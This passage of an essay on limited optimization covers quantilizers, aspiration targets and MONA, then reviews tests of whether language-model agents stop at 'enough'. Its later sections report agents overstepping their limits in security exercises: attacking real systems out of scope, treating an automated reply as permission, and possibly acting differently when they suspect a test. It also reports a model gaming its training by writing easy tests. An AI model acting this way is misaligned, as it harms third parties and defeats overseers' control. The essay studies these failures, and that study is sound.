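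Applying any of this to trained systems requires a link between the rewards used in training and the goals the system ends up with. In Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, the designer sets the goal directly by assigning a number to each outcome, and can rearrange those numbers freely. In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses only the rewards, and they caution that the trained network need not pursue reward, especially in situations unlike its training. They only speculate that different rewards would give advanced agents different internal goals. They also do not yet see how to apply their theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

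Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have tried to close part of this gap by considering all the goals that fit an agent's training. According to Clark, they found that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But their argument is also mathematical, and it assumes that training gives the agent such a goal. Only tests on real systems can show whether a trained agent has one and whether it stops once it has done enough.

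## Can the rule for choosing actions be made mild?

A threshold determines which plans are acceptable but not which one the agent will choose, so a capable agent may choose a drastic one. Designers could instead change the agent's rule for choosing. Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known rule of this kind while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and presented it at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

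### Picking at random from the top

A quantilizer has a base distribution D over actions, a utility function U and a fraction q. D could be the probability that a person in the quantilizer's position would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by U and keeps them from the top down until their total probability under D reaches q. It then picks at random among the actions it kept, in proportion to their probabilities under D.

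Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this as a new distribution Q. For each action a that the agent keeps,

Q(a) = D(a)/q,

and for each action it discards, Q(a) = 0. If the cut falls in the middle of an action's probability, that action gets whatever share brings the total to 1. With q = 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions the base distribution might produce.

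Dividing by q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as before, and the safety guarantee follows from this. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that U fails to count, and suppose it is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm from a quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from the base distribution. To apply this to a disaster, let c be 1 for actions that cause it and 0 for all others. If an action drawn from the base distribution has a one in a million chance of causing the disaster and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's action has at most a one in 10,000 chance. This holds even if U ranks the disastrous actions above all others, and the designers don't have to know which actions those are.

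The delivery firm's program illustrates the tradeoff in choosing q. As before, one candidate plan in a thousand uses the scanning trick and scores 1 but has a true value of 0. The other plans' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and equal their true values.

| q | Chance of choosing the trick | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.94 |
| 0.045 | 2.2% | 0.96 |
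| 0.01 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

At q = 0.1, the program gets most of the benefit of optimization and rarely uses the trick, but at q = 0.001, actions that use it make up the entire top fraction.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, it breaks the bound when all the hidden harm lies in that action. A rule that keeps the bound for every possible pattern of harm must therefore give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the most expected utility within those limits by giving the highest-ranked action its full allowance, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

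A commenter on *Explained Simply*, a post about quantilizers, regards this theorem as the important part of the work, since reinforcement learning from human feedback already includes a penalty for moving away from a base model. That penalty, usually on KL divergence, limits only an average, so a model can make a very rare response thousands of times as likely while barely increasing the penalty. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make any response at most 100 times as likely. The heavy-tailed rewards that make a KL penalty fail therefore can't make a quantilizer fail in the same way.

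The rule also gives the agent a reason to pass over the option it rates highest. Arbital explains that quantilizing amounts to maximizing expected utility on the assumption that an adversary can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, but can lower the expected utility of the agent's default action only by a limited amount. The adversary could easily harm an agent that put all its probability on one excellent outcome, so the agent spreads its choice over many good ones. Critics of satisficing ask why anyone would refuse the better of two options, and a quantilizer has a reason to do so because its ranking of them may be wrong.

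### What more computing does

Abundant computing does not change the bound, because neither q nor the harm done by the base distribution depends on the computer's speed. More computing does let the agent estimate each action's utility more accurately, which improves the ranking, and locate the cutoff more precisely.

A sampling version makes this visible. The program draws N candidate plans from the base distribution, ranks them, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. On average, N draws contain N × p disastrous plans, where p is the base chance of disaster. The program picks each of the qN plans at the top with probability 1/(qN), so the chance of disaster is at most

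N × p × 1/(qN) = p/q.

N cancels out. A program that draws a billion plans is no more likely to cause the disaster than one that draws a hundred.

The commenter on *Explained Simply* suggests drawing n actions and taking the best, an even simpler version that the commenter calls almost as good. This method, best-of-n, makes any action at most n times as likely as it is under the base distribution. With n = 100, it therefore meets the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, with slightly lower utility. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-100 averages 0.990 and the quantilizer 0.995.

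The two methods diverge as n grows. The next table assumes that the base chance of disaster is one in a million and that a disastrous plan scores highest.

| Plans drawn | Chance of disaster, taking the best | Chance of disaster, random choice from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |

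In the first row, the top 1% of a hundred plans is a single plan, so the two methods are identical. The same code can be either kind of satisficing. If the firm draws a hundred plans because that is all its computing budget allows, it is satisficing for tractability, and its risk rises as computing gets cheaper. If it sets n at 100 because it has decided to accept at most a hundredfold increase in risk, it is satisficing for restraint. An observer can tell which only by seeing whether n changes when the budget does.

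Fixing n or q isn't enough if the base distribution changes. Suppose the firm trains a new model on the plans that best-of-100 selected, then uses that model as the base for another round of best-of-100. The second round can again make a plan up to a hundred times as likely, so after both rounds a plan can be up to 10,000 times as likely as it was under the original base. If each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of selected plans, three rounds are equivalent to taking the best of a million, which gives a top-scoring one-in-a-million plan a 63% chance of being chosen. A firm with abundant computing can run such rounds without exceeding the limit in any of them.

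### When one choice follows another

A similar multiplication happens within a single task. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, each of which the base distribution takes one time in a hundred. The chance of all three is one in a million. If the agent chooses whole plans with q = 0.01, the chance rises to at most one in 10,000. But if it chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 and ranks the harmful step highest each time, it is certain to take all three.

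Choosing whole plans preserves the guarantee but leaves little room for improvement in long tasks. With q = 0.01, the agent can make any plan up to a hundred times as likely. If that increase is spread evenly over forty steps, each step becomes only about 12% more likely. An agent that has to get forty steps right, each of which people usually get wrong, will hardly ever succeed.

Risk also adds up across separate tasks. A quantilizer that makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with 1% for people making the same decisions according to the base distribution. A firm that replaces its dispatchers with a program will probably have it make many more decisions than they did, so the firm has to set q by the total number of decisions rather than the risk of each.

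According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in some situations, including repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of an agent making a sequence of decisions in an uncertain environment. It generalizes quantilization in repeated games with an assumption that costs are independent. Under that assumption, an algorithm can compute the policy in polynomial time, so this kind of quantilization is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. A disaster that needs several steps to fit together strains this assumption, because the harm of one step then depends on the others.

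### What the designers have to supply

The guarantee caps a quantilizer's expected harm at a multiple of the base distribution's, so it is useful only if the base distribution does little harm. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. Records of human behaviour are one candidate, since people rarely cause disasters. A uniform distribution over actions is a poor candidate, because quantilizers that use one still tend to favour larger sets of options, as Turner and Tadepalli found.

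Rare harms are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a base distribution causes disaster less than once in a million choices, the designers would need about three million trials without a disaster. They would also need to be able to recognise a disaster, and their trials would have to resemble the situations the agent will work in. An action that is harmless when a dispatcher takes it once a year may do harm when a program takes it daily.

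Even with a good estimate, designers still have to choose q. According to Demski and Garrabrant, if the average error of the base distribution is below c, selecting from the top fraction q leads to an average overestimate of at most c/q. Designers who can accept an error of r should set q = c/r. For example, with c = 0.001 and r = 0.05, they would keep the top 2%. If c is really 0.01, the average error could be as high as 0.5. Demski and Garrabrant worry that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the delivery example, the program's average score keeps rising as q falls to 0.001, where the program delivers nothing.

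*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a quantilizing agent whose reward signal may be wrong. It also takes the threshold as given, and lists as an open problem how an agent might adapt the threshold as it gains experience. Such an agent would control its own threshold, which is the one setting that keeps it mild.

The proxy must also never underestimate true performance. Carey splits true performance into the proxy score U and an unstated part I, and assumes that people's demonstrations lose at most k on average through the unstated part. If the unstated part is never positive, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. If it can be positive, this guarantee no longer holds.

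Suppose half of a dispatcher's usual plans please customers in ways worth 1,000 points that the score omits, and the other half annoy them by the same amount. The average omission is zero, so k is zero. If the score ranks the annoying half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only annoying plans and lose 1,000 points each time. The same argument works for a loss of any size. Carey proves that when the value the score omits has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. When that value has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimization gives the best guarantee, not anything in between.

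### Tests with a car, a hopper and a pinball table

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, a car sits in a valley between two hills and should reach the finish line quickly, but its reward depends on how far to the right it is. In the second, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but its reward depends on how far it leans forward. The third is a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer does not want.

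To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked recordings of human play by the flawed reward, kept the top fraction, and trained a network to imitate it. The comparison agents either imitated all the recordings or maximized the flawed reward through reinforcement learning. The maximizing agents exploited the reward's flaws. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

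Quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in all three environments. They did not consistently beat plain imitation, which ignores the reward and copies the people. At hopping, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but larger fractions gave little improvement. In the other two environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

The theory also didn't predict where quantilization would work best. Only the pinball game met the conditions of the guarantee, since trapping the ball could only lower the true score, yet the clearest success came in hopping. Carey points to two gaps between the theory and the programs. The quantilizers had a limited number of recordings instead of the full distribution behind them, and the trained networks only approximated the behaviour they were meant to imitate. Pinball had 380 recordings, so the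 top 1% would contain about four. These small experiments from 2019 give little evidence about how a quantilizer built on a modern language model would behave.

### Would a quantilizer remain one?

According to Arbital, the main advantage of a quantilizer over a satisficer is that it is less likely to become a maximizer or build a more powerful optimizer. MIRI explains that using a maximizer may be an excellent way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution assigns a very low probability to handing decisions to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do it, however high the expected utility.

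Demski and Garrabrant are less hopeful because they think a quantilizer has "no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds other agents.

Both claims can be true. The bound applies to self-modification as it does to any other action, so if the base chance of building a maximizer is one in a million, the chance that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 builds one is at most one in 10,000 per choice. The bound makes the change unlikely but doesn't make the agent prefer successors that quantilize, so a quantilizer is not reflectively stable. It will probably keep its rule while changing the rule is unusual in the base distribution, but over enough decisions even an unusual change becomes likely.

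Handing a problem to an optimizer may be ordinary behavior. Suppose dispatchers run a route-optimizing program one day in twenty, and the agent's utility function ranks this above everything else they do. Running the optimizer then has a base probability of 5%, more than enough to fill the top 1%, so the quantilizer will run it every time. For engineers who write software or train models, building an optimizer is part of the job. The bound still applies to the resulting harm, and it is some reassurance if dispatchers' optimizers have been harmless. But the records would cover only the optimizers people have used so far, and a more powerful one could do harm that the estimate leaves out.

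### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his collaborators instead give the agent a target for the expected total of some measured quantity. They call this target an aspiration, and exceeding it is no better than meeting it. A satisficer told to get at least 20 apples may still get as many as it can, but an agent told to get 20 on average must not average more than that.

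*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* sets out how the agent does this. Before acting, it uses its model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest expected total it could reach from each situation and after each action. It then repeats four steps:

1. For each action, find the reachable total e(a) that is closest to the current target E.
2. Choose one action a₋ whose e(a₋) is at or below the target, and another, a₊, whose e(a₊) is at or above it.
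3. Take a₊ with probability p = (E − e(a₋)) / (e(a₊) − e(a₋)), and otherwise take a₋. If the two values are equal, any p will do.
4. After seeing the result, set a new target at the same relative position within the new range as e(a) had within the range for the action taken.

In the worked example, a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus that reaches the market in time on two trips out of three. At the market it buys either 3 apples or 6. On average, staying at home gives 0 apples, walking gives between 3 and 6, and taking the bus gives between 2 and 4.

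If the robot considers walking and staying at home, the totals closest to its target of 2.5 apples are 3 and 0. It walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples, which averages 2.5. If it considers the bus instead, the target lies within the bus's range, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. When the bus arrives in time, the robot sets its new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75, so it buys six apples a quarter of the time and three otherwise. The bus arrives in time on two trips out of three, so the average is again 2.5.

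The expected total is guaranteed to equal the target exactly, as long as the world model is correct and the target lies between the lowest and highest reachable totals. The proof works backward from the end of the task. The probability in step 3 makes the average of the two actions equal the target, and the rescaling in step 4 keeps the average unchanged across the possible results.

Hitting a target on average does not make behaviour mild. An agent could do so by maximizing with some probability and minimizing the rest of the time. In the post's example, an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Many pairs of actions can meet a given target, so the algorithm does not need such extremes, and its designers can favour safer ones.

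*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The goal becomes a set of acceptable results, such as ten apples or oranges in total at no more than one euro each. With d quantities, the agent finds d + 1 policies whose expected results surround an acceptable point, and uses them to keep its later targets reachable. Once it has these policies, preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions in the world model. The method needs a finite model in which no situation recurs.

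Dima and colleagues suggest several safety criteria for choosing among the actions that remain open. One measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it tried, so that it can avoid positions where a malfunction would do great damage. Another measures how far it departs from a default policy, perhaps one learned from people. They advise against minimizing any of these measures, since a safety measure can be as flawed as any other objective. Instead, they suggest that the agent choose at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. They argue that a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way, but this is true only if most of the adequate actions are harmless.

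A simple criterion that sounds moderate can lead to extreme actions. Suppose an agent has a week to end up with 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. If it follows a rule that keeps the number of apples it still needs near the middle of the range it can still reach, it will harvest the maximum of six on each of the first two days.

More computing helps this agent calculate its ranges but doesn't change its target, so its restraint doesn't depend on computing being scarce. But the guarantee applies only to the measured quantity. If the firm asks for 200 "delivered" scans, the agent can meet the target exactly by scanning 200 parcels at the depot. A quantilizer would at least limit how often it used that trick, whereas an aspiration-based agent limits it only if one of its safety criteria happens to penalize the trick.

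The published tests show that the method is computationally feasible in small environments, but not that it prevents harmful behaviour. Dima and colleagues searched for suitable policies in random environments with two actions and two possible results at each step, and found that the average number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. They also mention preliminary results suggesting that an agent can learn the single-quantity version by trial and error.

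### Limiting the amount of optimization or the kind

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety raises a practical objection to limiting the amount of optimization. A general limit applies to every decision, so the system performs worse even on the great majority of decisions, where hard optimization would do no harm.

The mathematics of the quantilizer supports part of this objection. The factor of 1/q limits the chance of rare good outcomes as strictly as rare bad ones. If one action in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in 10,000 attempts, even if it ranks that action first. Arbital raises the related concern that a quantilizer would fall short of good long-run outcomes that are very improbable given the way things are now. The loss is small where good actions are common. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, choosing from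 the top 1% gave an average of 0.995 when the best possible score was 1.

According to the paper, a more promising approach is to limit the kind of optimization, using a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for every reward that follows, so an agent can learn to take a first step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easy to get. Under MONA, each action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. However hard the agent optimizes each step, it gains nothing from setting up a later reward in a way the overseer does not approve of.

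Suppose the delivery program first writes the rule for what counts as a delivery and then plans routes that are scored by that rule. With ordinary training, it may learn to write "scanned anywhere", because this makes route planning trivial. With MONA, its reward for writing the rule depends on the manager's approval of the rule and not on the later route scores. The manager only has to prefer a sensible rule to a lax one and doesn't have to foresee the scanning trick.

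Sebastian Farquhar and other Google DeepMind researchers tested MONA in 2025 on two language-model tasks with two steps each and on a longer task in a simulated grid. In one of the language tasks, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA prevented this multi-step trick and those that ordinary training produced in the other two tasks.

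MONA does not prevent a trick that fits into one step, and more computing would help an agent find whatever wins approval within that step. MONA also limits performance, since an agent can't learn a long strategy if the overseer doesn't recognize the value of its early steps.

Defenders of limits on optimization have three replies. A lower proxy score is not always a loss, since Carey's maximizers earned high rewards for behaviour nobody wanted. Developers already accept such a limit when they add a KL penalty to training. And the limit need not apply everywhere. MIRI describes a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, in which the agent must have a low impact only in a domain the designers specify. A delivery program might optimize the order of its stops without restraint but quantilize any action that changes customer records. The designers would then have to know in advance which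 domains are dangerous, and the scanning trick suggests that they may not.

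## Do today's AI agents stop when the task is done?

Most of today's AI agents are language models that carry out a task over many steps, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. They have no built-in quantilizer fraction or aspiration level. Whether they settle for enough depends on their training and instructions, so researchers have to test them to find out. An agent can fail by carrying on after it has reached its target, or by breaking its limits when it can't reach the target within them.

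### Holding a quantity at a level

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks where it is possible to have too much. In the simplest task, the model should keep one quantity in a simulated body near a target. The level drifts up or down at random, and at each step the model replies with the number of potatoes to eat, which raises the level. If the level is too high, the model can only eat nothing and wait. Food is unlimited, but straying outside a small margin around the target lowers the reward. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps, with the full history in view.

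Both models mostly kept the single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often began well but in some runs pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini took 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35 over the next four steps. By step 99 it was taking 325 at a time, and the quantity ended 10,978 above its target of 100.

In another task, the model divides up to ten units per step between two resources. Each extra unit of a resource earns less the more the model already has, so an even split is best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted from an even split to taking ten units of one resource and none of the other, a pattern it kept up for the last 90 steps. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. If the reward from each resource grew with the logarithm of its total, the model would have earned about 75% of what an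 even split earns. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance, but some runs still failed.

### Runaway behaviour without a maximizer

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimization. But they designed the tasks to reward the intended behaviour most, so a model that maximized its reward would have kept both quantities near their targets. GPT-4o mini wasn't maximizing consumption either, because food was unlimited and it could have asked for a million units at the first step. Its larger requests went up by five at a time, as if it were continuing a number sequence. Claude 3.5 Haiku's share for one resource also climbed in steps, from 5 to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the most the rules allowed.

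Clark defines an agent as goal-directed if its behaviour is close to maximizing some objective, and notes that any measure of this depends on which objective is tested. Neither the stated reward nor the amount consumed fits these runs. One of Pihlakas and Kuriakose's hypotheses fits better. It is that language models tend to continue patterns in their recent output, which would not be maximizing at all. They also suggest that the models may fall back on treating more as better, and so maximize the wrong thing, or that training may favour adding up rewards in a way that makes it best to put everything into one objective. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right, but under any of them the overshooting would be a side effect of training.

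We also can't tell from the study how common the problem is. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified failures by reading the logs and reported no overall failure rates, and in some runs the models succeeded throughout. Even if a model had no failures in ten runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also prompted the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have discouraged moderation. They tested only two models, which is too few to establish a trend, and both date from 2024 and are much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

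*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) covers more models. Copies of one model share a simulated fishery and pass if some fish remain for all 12 months. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Mistral-7B and all the Llama and Qwen models failed. They typically took more than 70% of the fish in the first harvest, and the stock collapsed within a month or two. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and some other models took less than half at first and passed.

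The stronger models held back more, but holding back also produces the largest catch over time. Suppose a lake contains 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the fishers leave doubles by the next month, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Taking 50 tonnes a month gives 600 tonnes over a year, while taking everything at once gives 100. A capable maximizer would also leave half the fish, so the fishery tests foresight more than willingness to stop at enough. GPT-4o mini took too much in the fishery but too little in a *BioBlue* task about harvesting potatoes that regrow. Its behaviour seems to depend heavily on the setting, so it is hard to call the model greedy or moderate in general.

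### Stopping early, searching on and running out

Some tasks require judgement about when to stop. In *SimulCost* (2026), language models choose the settings for physics simulations, and every attempt adds to the total computation used. A simulation has converged when a finer grid or shorter time step would barely change the answer. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that models sometimes accepted the first converged result, even when it had taken a suspiciously large or small amount of computing, which suggested that something was wrong. At other times, a model converged early but kept looking for an "optimal solution", despite explicit instructions that every attempt added to the total. Models also chose much finer resolutions than they needed.

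*SimulCost* classifies the unnecessary searching as a misunderstanding of instructions. An agent that maximized the value of its result, minus a penalty for the computation it used, would have stopped sooner. Continuing to search after success therefore looks more like poor judgement about when more computation is worthwhile than strong optimization, and a more capable model might do less of it. The experts' examples do not show how often each error occurred, or whether better models make fewer errors.

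Users can also control how long an agent works. A token budget limits how much text a model may process or generate, and an effort setting adjusts how much computation it spends on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its summary of a study of computing limits that raising the usual caps changes both the capability evaluators measure and the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. An agent that stops at its cap may just have run out of budget. Stopping at a cap is satisficing for tractability, with a person setting the limit, and it ends when someone raises the cap.

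Varying an agent's budget can still help to reveal a habit of stopping. Suppose an agent has to find a route of no more than 60 minutes, and finds one of 38 minutes after using 2,000 tokens. If it stops there whether its budget is 10,000 tokens or a million, the budget did not make it stop. If it uses the whole budget both times, it will search more as computing gets cheaper. Low effort settings make the habit harder to observe, because an agent may have learned to treat them as an instruction to finish quickly.

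### When no permitted plan works

Several incidents in 2026 involved agents that had not yet reached their targets. In one exercise, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks. The agents had to solve security challenges such as finding a protected piece of data, and some took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's explanation that, faced with a difficult objective, "the agent kept searching for a way through". AISI had deliberately made the tests hard, and faults in the setup led some agents to conclude wrongly that there was no solution within the permitted area.

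The prompt did not explicitly tell the agents what they could do with their internet access, which AISI considers a possible cause of the unsanctioned actions. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of those actions, says the prompt did name the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not.

The goal was bounded, because finding the protected data would have completed the task. Simon's house seller lowers the aspiration level when acceptable offers are scarce, but these agents kept the same target and looked for a solution where they had no permission to go. The incidents are therefore evidence about whether agents give up when they should. They don't show whether the agents would have kept collecting data after finding what they needed.

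The most detailed evidence about causes comes from Anthropic's assessment of four incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points in the incident transcripts, changed the evidence shown to them, and checked whether they acted differently.

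Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that it had misunderstood the scope of the task and failed to check. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for Claude Mythos 5. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and clearer evidence that they were real did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

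*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly distinguishes mistakes, in which a system does harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. Its broad sense of "knowingly" includes acting on a bias learned in training. By these definitions, the Opus 4.7 case is more like a mistake than the Mythos 5 case, which is closer to misalignment. Anthropic regards both behaviours as misaligned.

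Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued any goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. It calls one of the problems recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. An agent would behave this way if it maximized its chance of finishing and gave too little weight to anything else, or if it had learned to persist without weighing outcomes at all. Anthropic found no single cause in training. Biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued. More alignment training reduced it.

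Some of the models did try to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task. An agent's willingness to stop helps little if its environment gives it no way to stop, and test designers can add one without changing the model.

Incidents as severe as these four seem to be rare. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

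### Does overreach grow with capability?

In September 2026, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, run before the model's public release and with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks, so unclear wording can't explain all of them.

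Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. If a person with the power to refuse had answered instead, some of these attacks might have been prevented, but nobody tested this.

Completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. Astra and Sol would have had the completion rates AISI found if each had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, with Astra succeeding in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often than Sol. AISI mainly cautions that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

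OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite ranking of the two models. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and found that its newer models also overreached less.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
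|---|---|---|
| AISI: completes an out-of-scope attack in a simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| OpenAI: goes beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Anthropic: takes a severely harmful action in a copy of the incident | Claude Mythos 5: about 80% | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |

OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In browsing and workplace tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. These are companies' assessments of their own products, but they cover more ordinary work than AISI's test does. A model could improve on everyday tasks and still overreach more often in a difficult security exercise.

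*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that the more capable an optimizer becomes, the less people can rely on the usual constraints. It draws on anecdotes, such as simulated agents that exploited bugs in a physics engine to "surf" on boxes. These anecdotes show what optimizers can do, but people collect them because they are surprising, so they rarely include capable systems that stayed within their limits. The comparisons in the table also leave the question open, because successive models differ in both training and capability, and either could explain a change in behaviour.

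### Agents that follow goals as people state them

Language agents may not be maximizers of any kind. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend a version of this view in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They describe agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, which a language model uses to work out what to do. People can therefore give such an agent a goal by writing it down, without first reducing it to a score. If the goal is to get a parcel to a customer by noon, a model that can interpret ordinary language should treat arrival at 11:40 as good enough, and should not count a scan at the depot as delivery.

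Some of the evidence supports them. Both *BioBlue* models could hold a single quantity at its target, and a hint about balance improved their performance. Claude Opus 4.7 became less likely to attack when it saw signs that it had no permission. Anthropic looked for goals beyond the assigned tasks and found none. A single hidden objective would poorly explain why GPT-4o mini took too many fish and too few potatoes.

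But an agent can understand a stated goal and still pursue it badly. *SimulCost* describes models that kept searching although the instructions mentioned the cost, and Astra sometimes left the permitted area after AISI had spelled it out. Developers now train agents with reinforcement learning, so the agents' behaviour may also depend on habits that are not part of any written goal. The incidents suggest that an agent can safely follow a stated goal only if it also gives enough weight to limits that people state less clearly or leave out. Neglecting such limits is a different danger from pursuing one fixed objective, and a threshold in the goal would do little to prevent it.

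### Telling a habit of stopping from limited ability

An agent that returns a 38-minute route may have stopped because that route was good enough, or it may be unable to find the 31-minute one. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving the agent the same map with two instructions, one asking for any route of 60 minutes or less and the other for the fastest route. If the agent finds the 31-minute route only when asked for the fastest, it can do better but stops early because of how it responds to the first instruction. Repeating the test with larger computing budgets and more capable models would show whether this continues as computing becomes abundant. Researchers would also need to remove any penalty for using computation, since an agent that stops to save tokens is still satisficing for tractability.

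Tests of overreach need a similar check on ability. Evaluators could count attempts separately from successes, and confirm that a model that never completes an out-of-scope action can do so when authorised. They could also compare tasks that have a permitted solution with tasks that have none. An agent that exceeds its limits only when no permitted solution works has trouble giving up, whereas one that exceeds them even when a permitted solution is available may be seeking a higher score or may have misunderstood the limits. Changing only the evidence about permission, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7, helps to distinguish score-seeking from misunderstanding.

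To find out whether the habit comes from training, researchers would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without particular tasks. One company's successive products differ in too many other ways for this comparison. Ruling out a rare failure also takes many trials, which are informative only if the agent behaves the same way when it thinks the situation is real. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in the copied incident only after correctly stating that it was a simulation, so it is unclear what they would have done on a real network.
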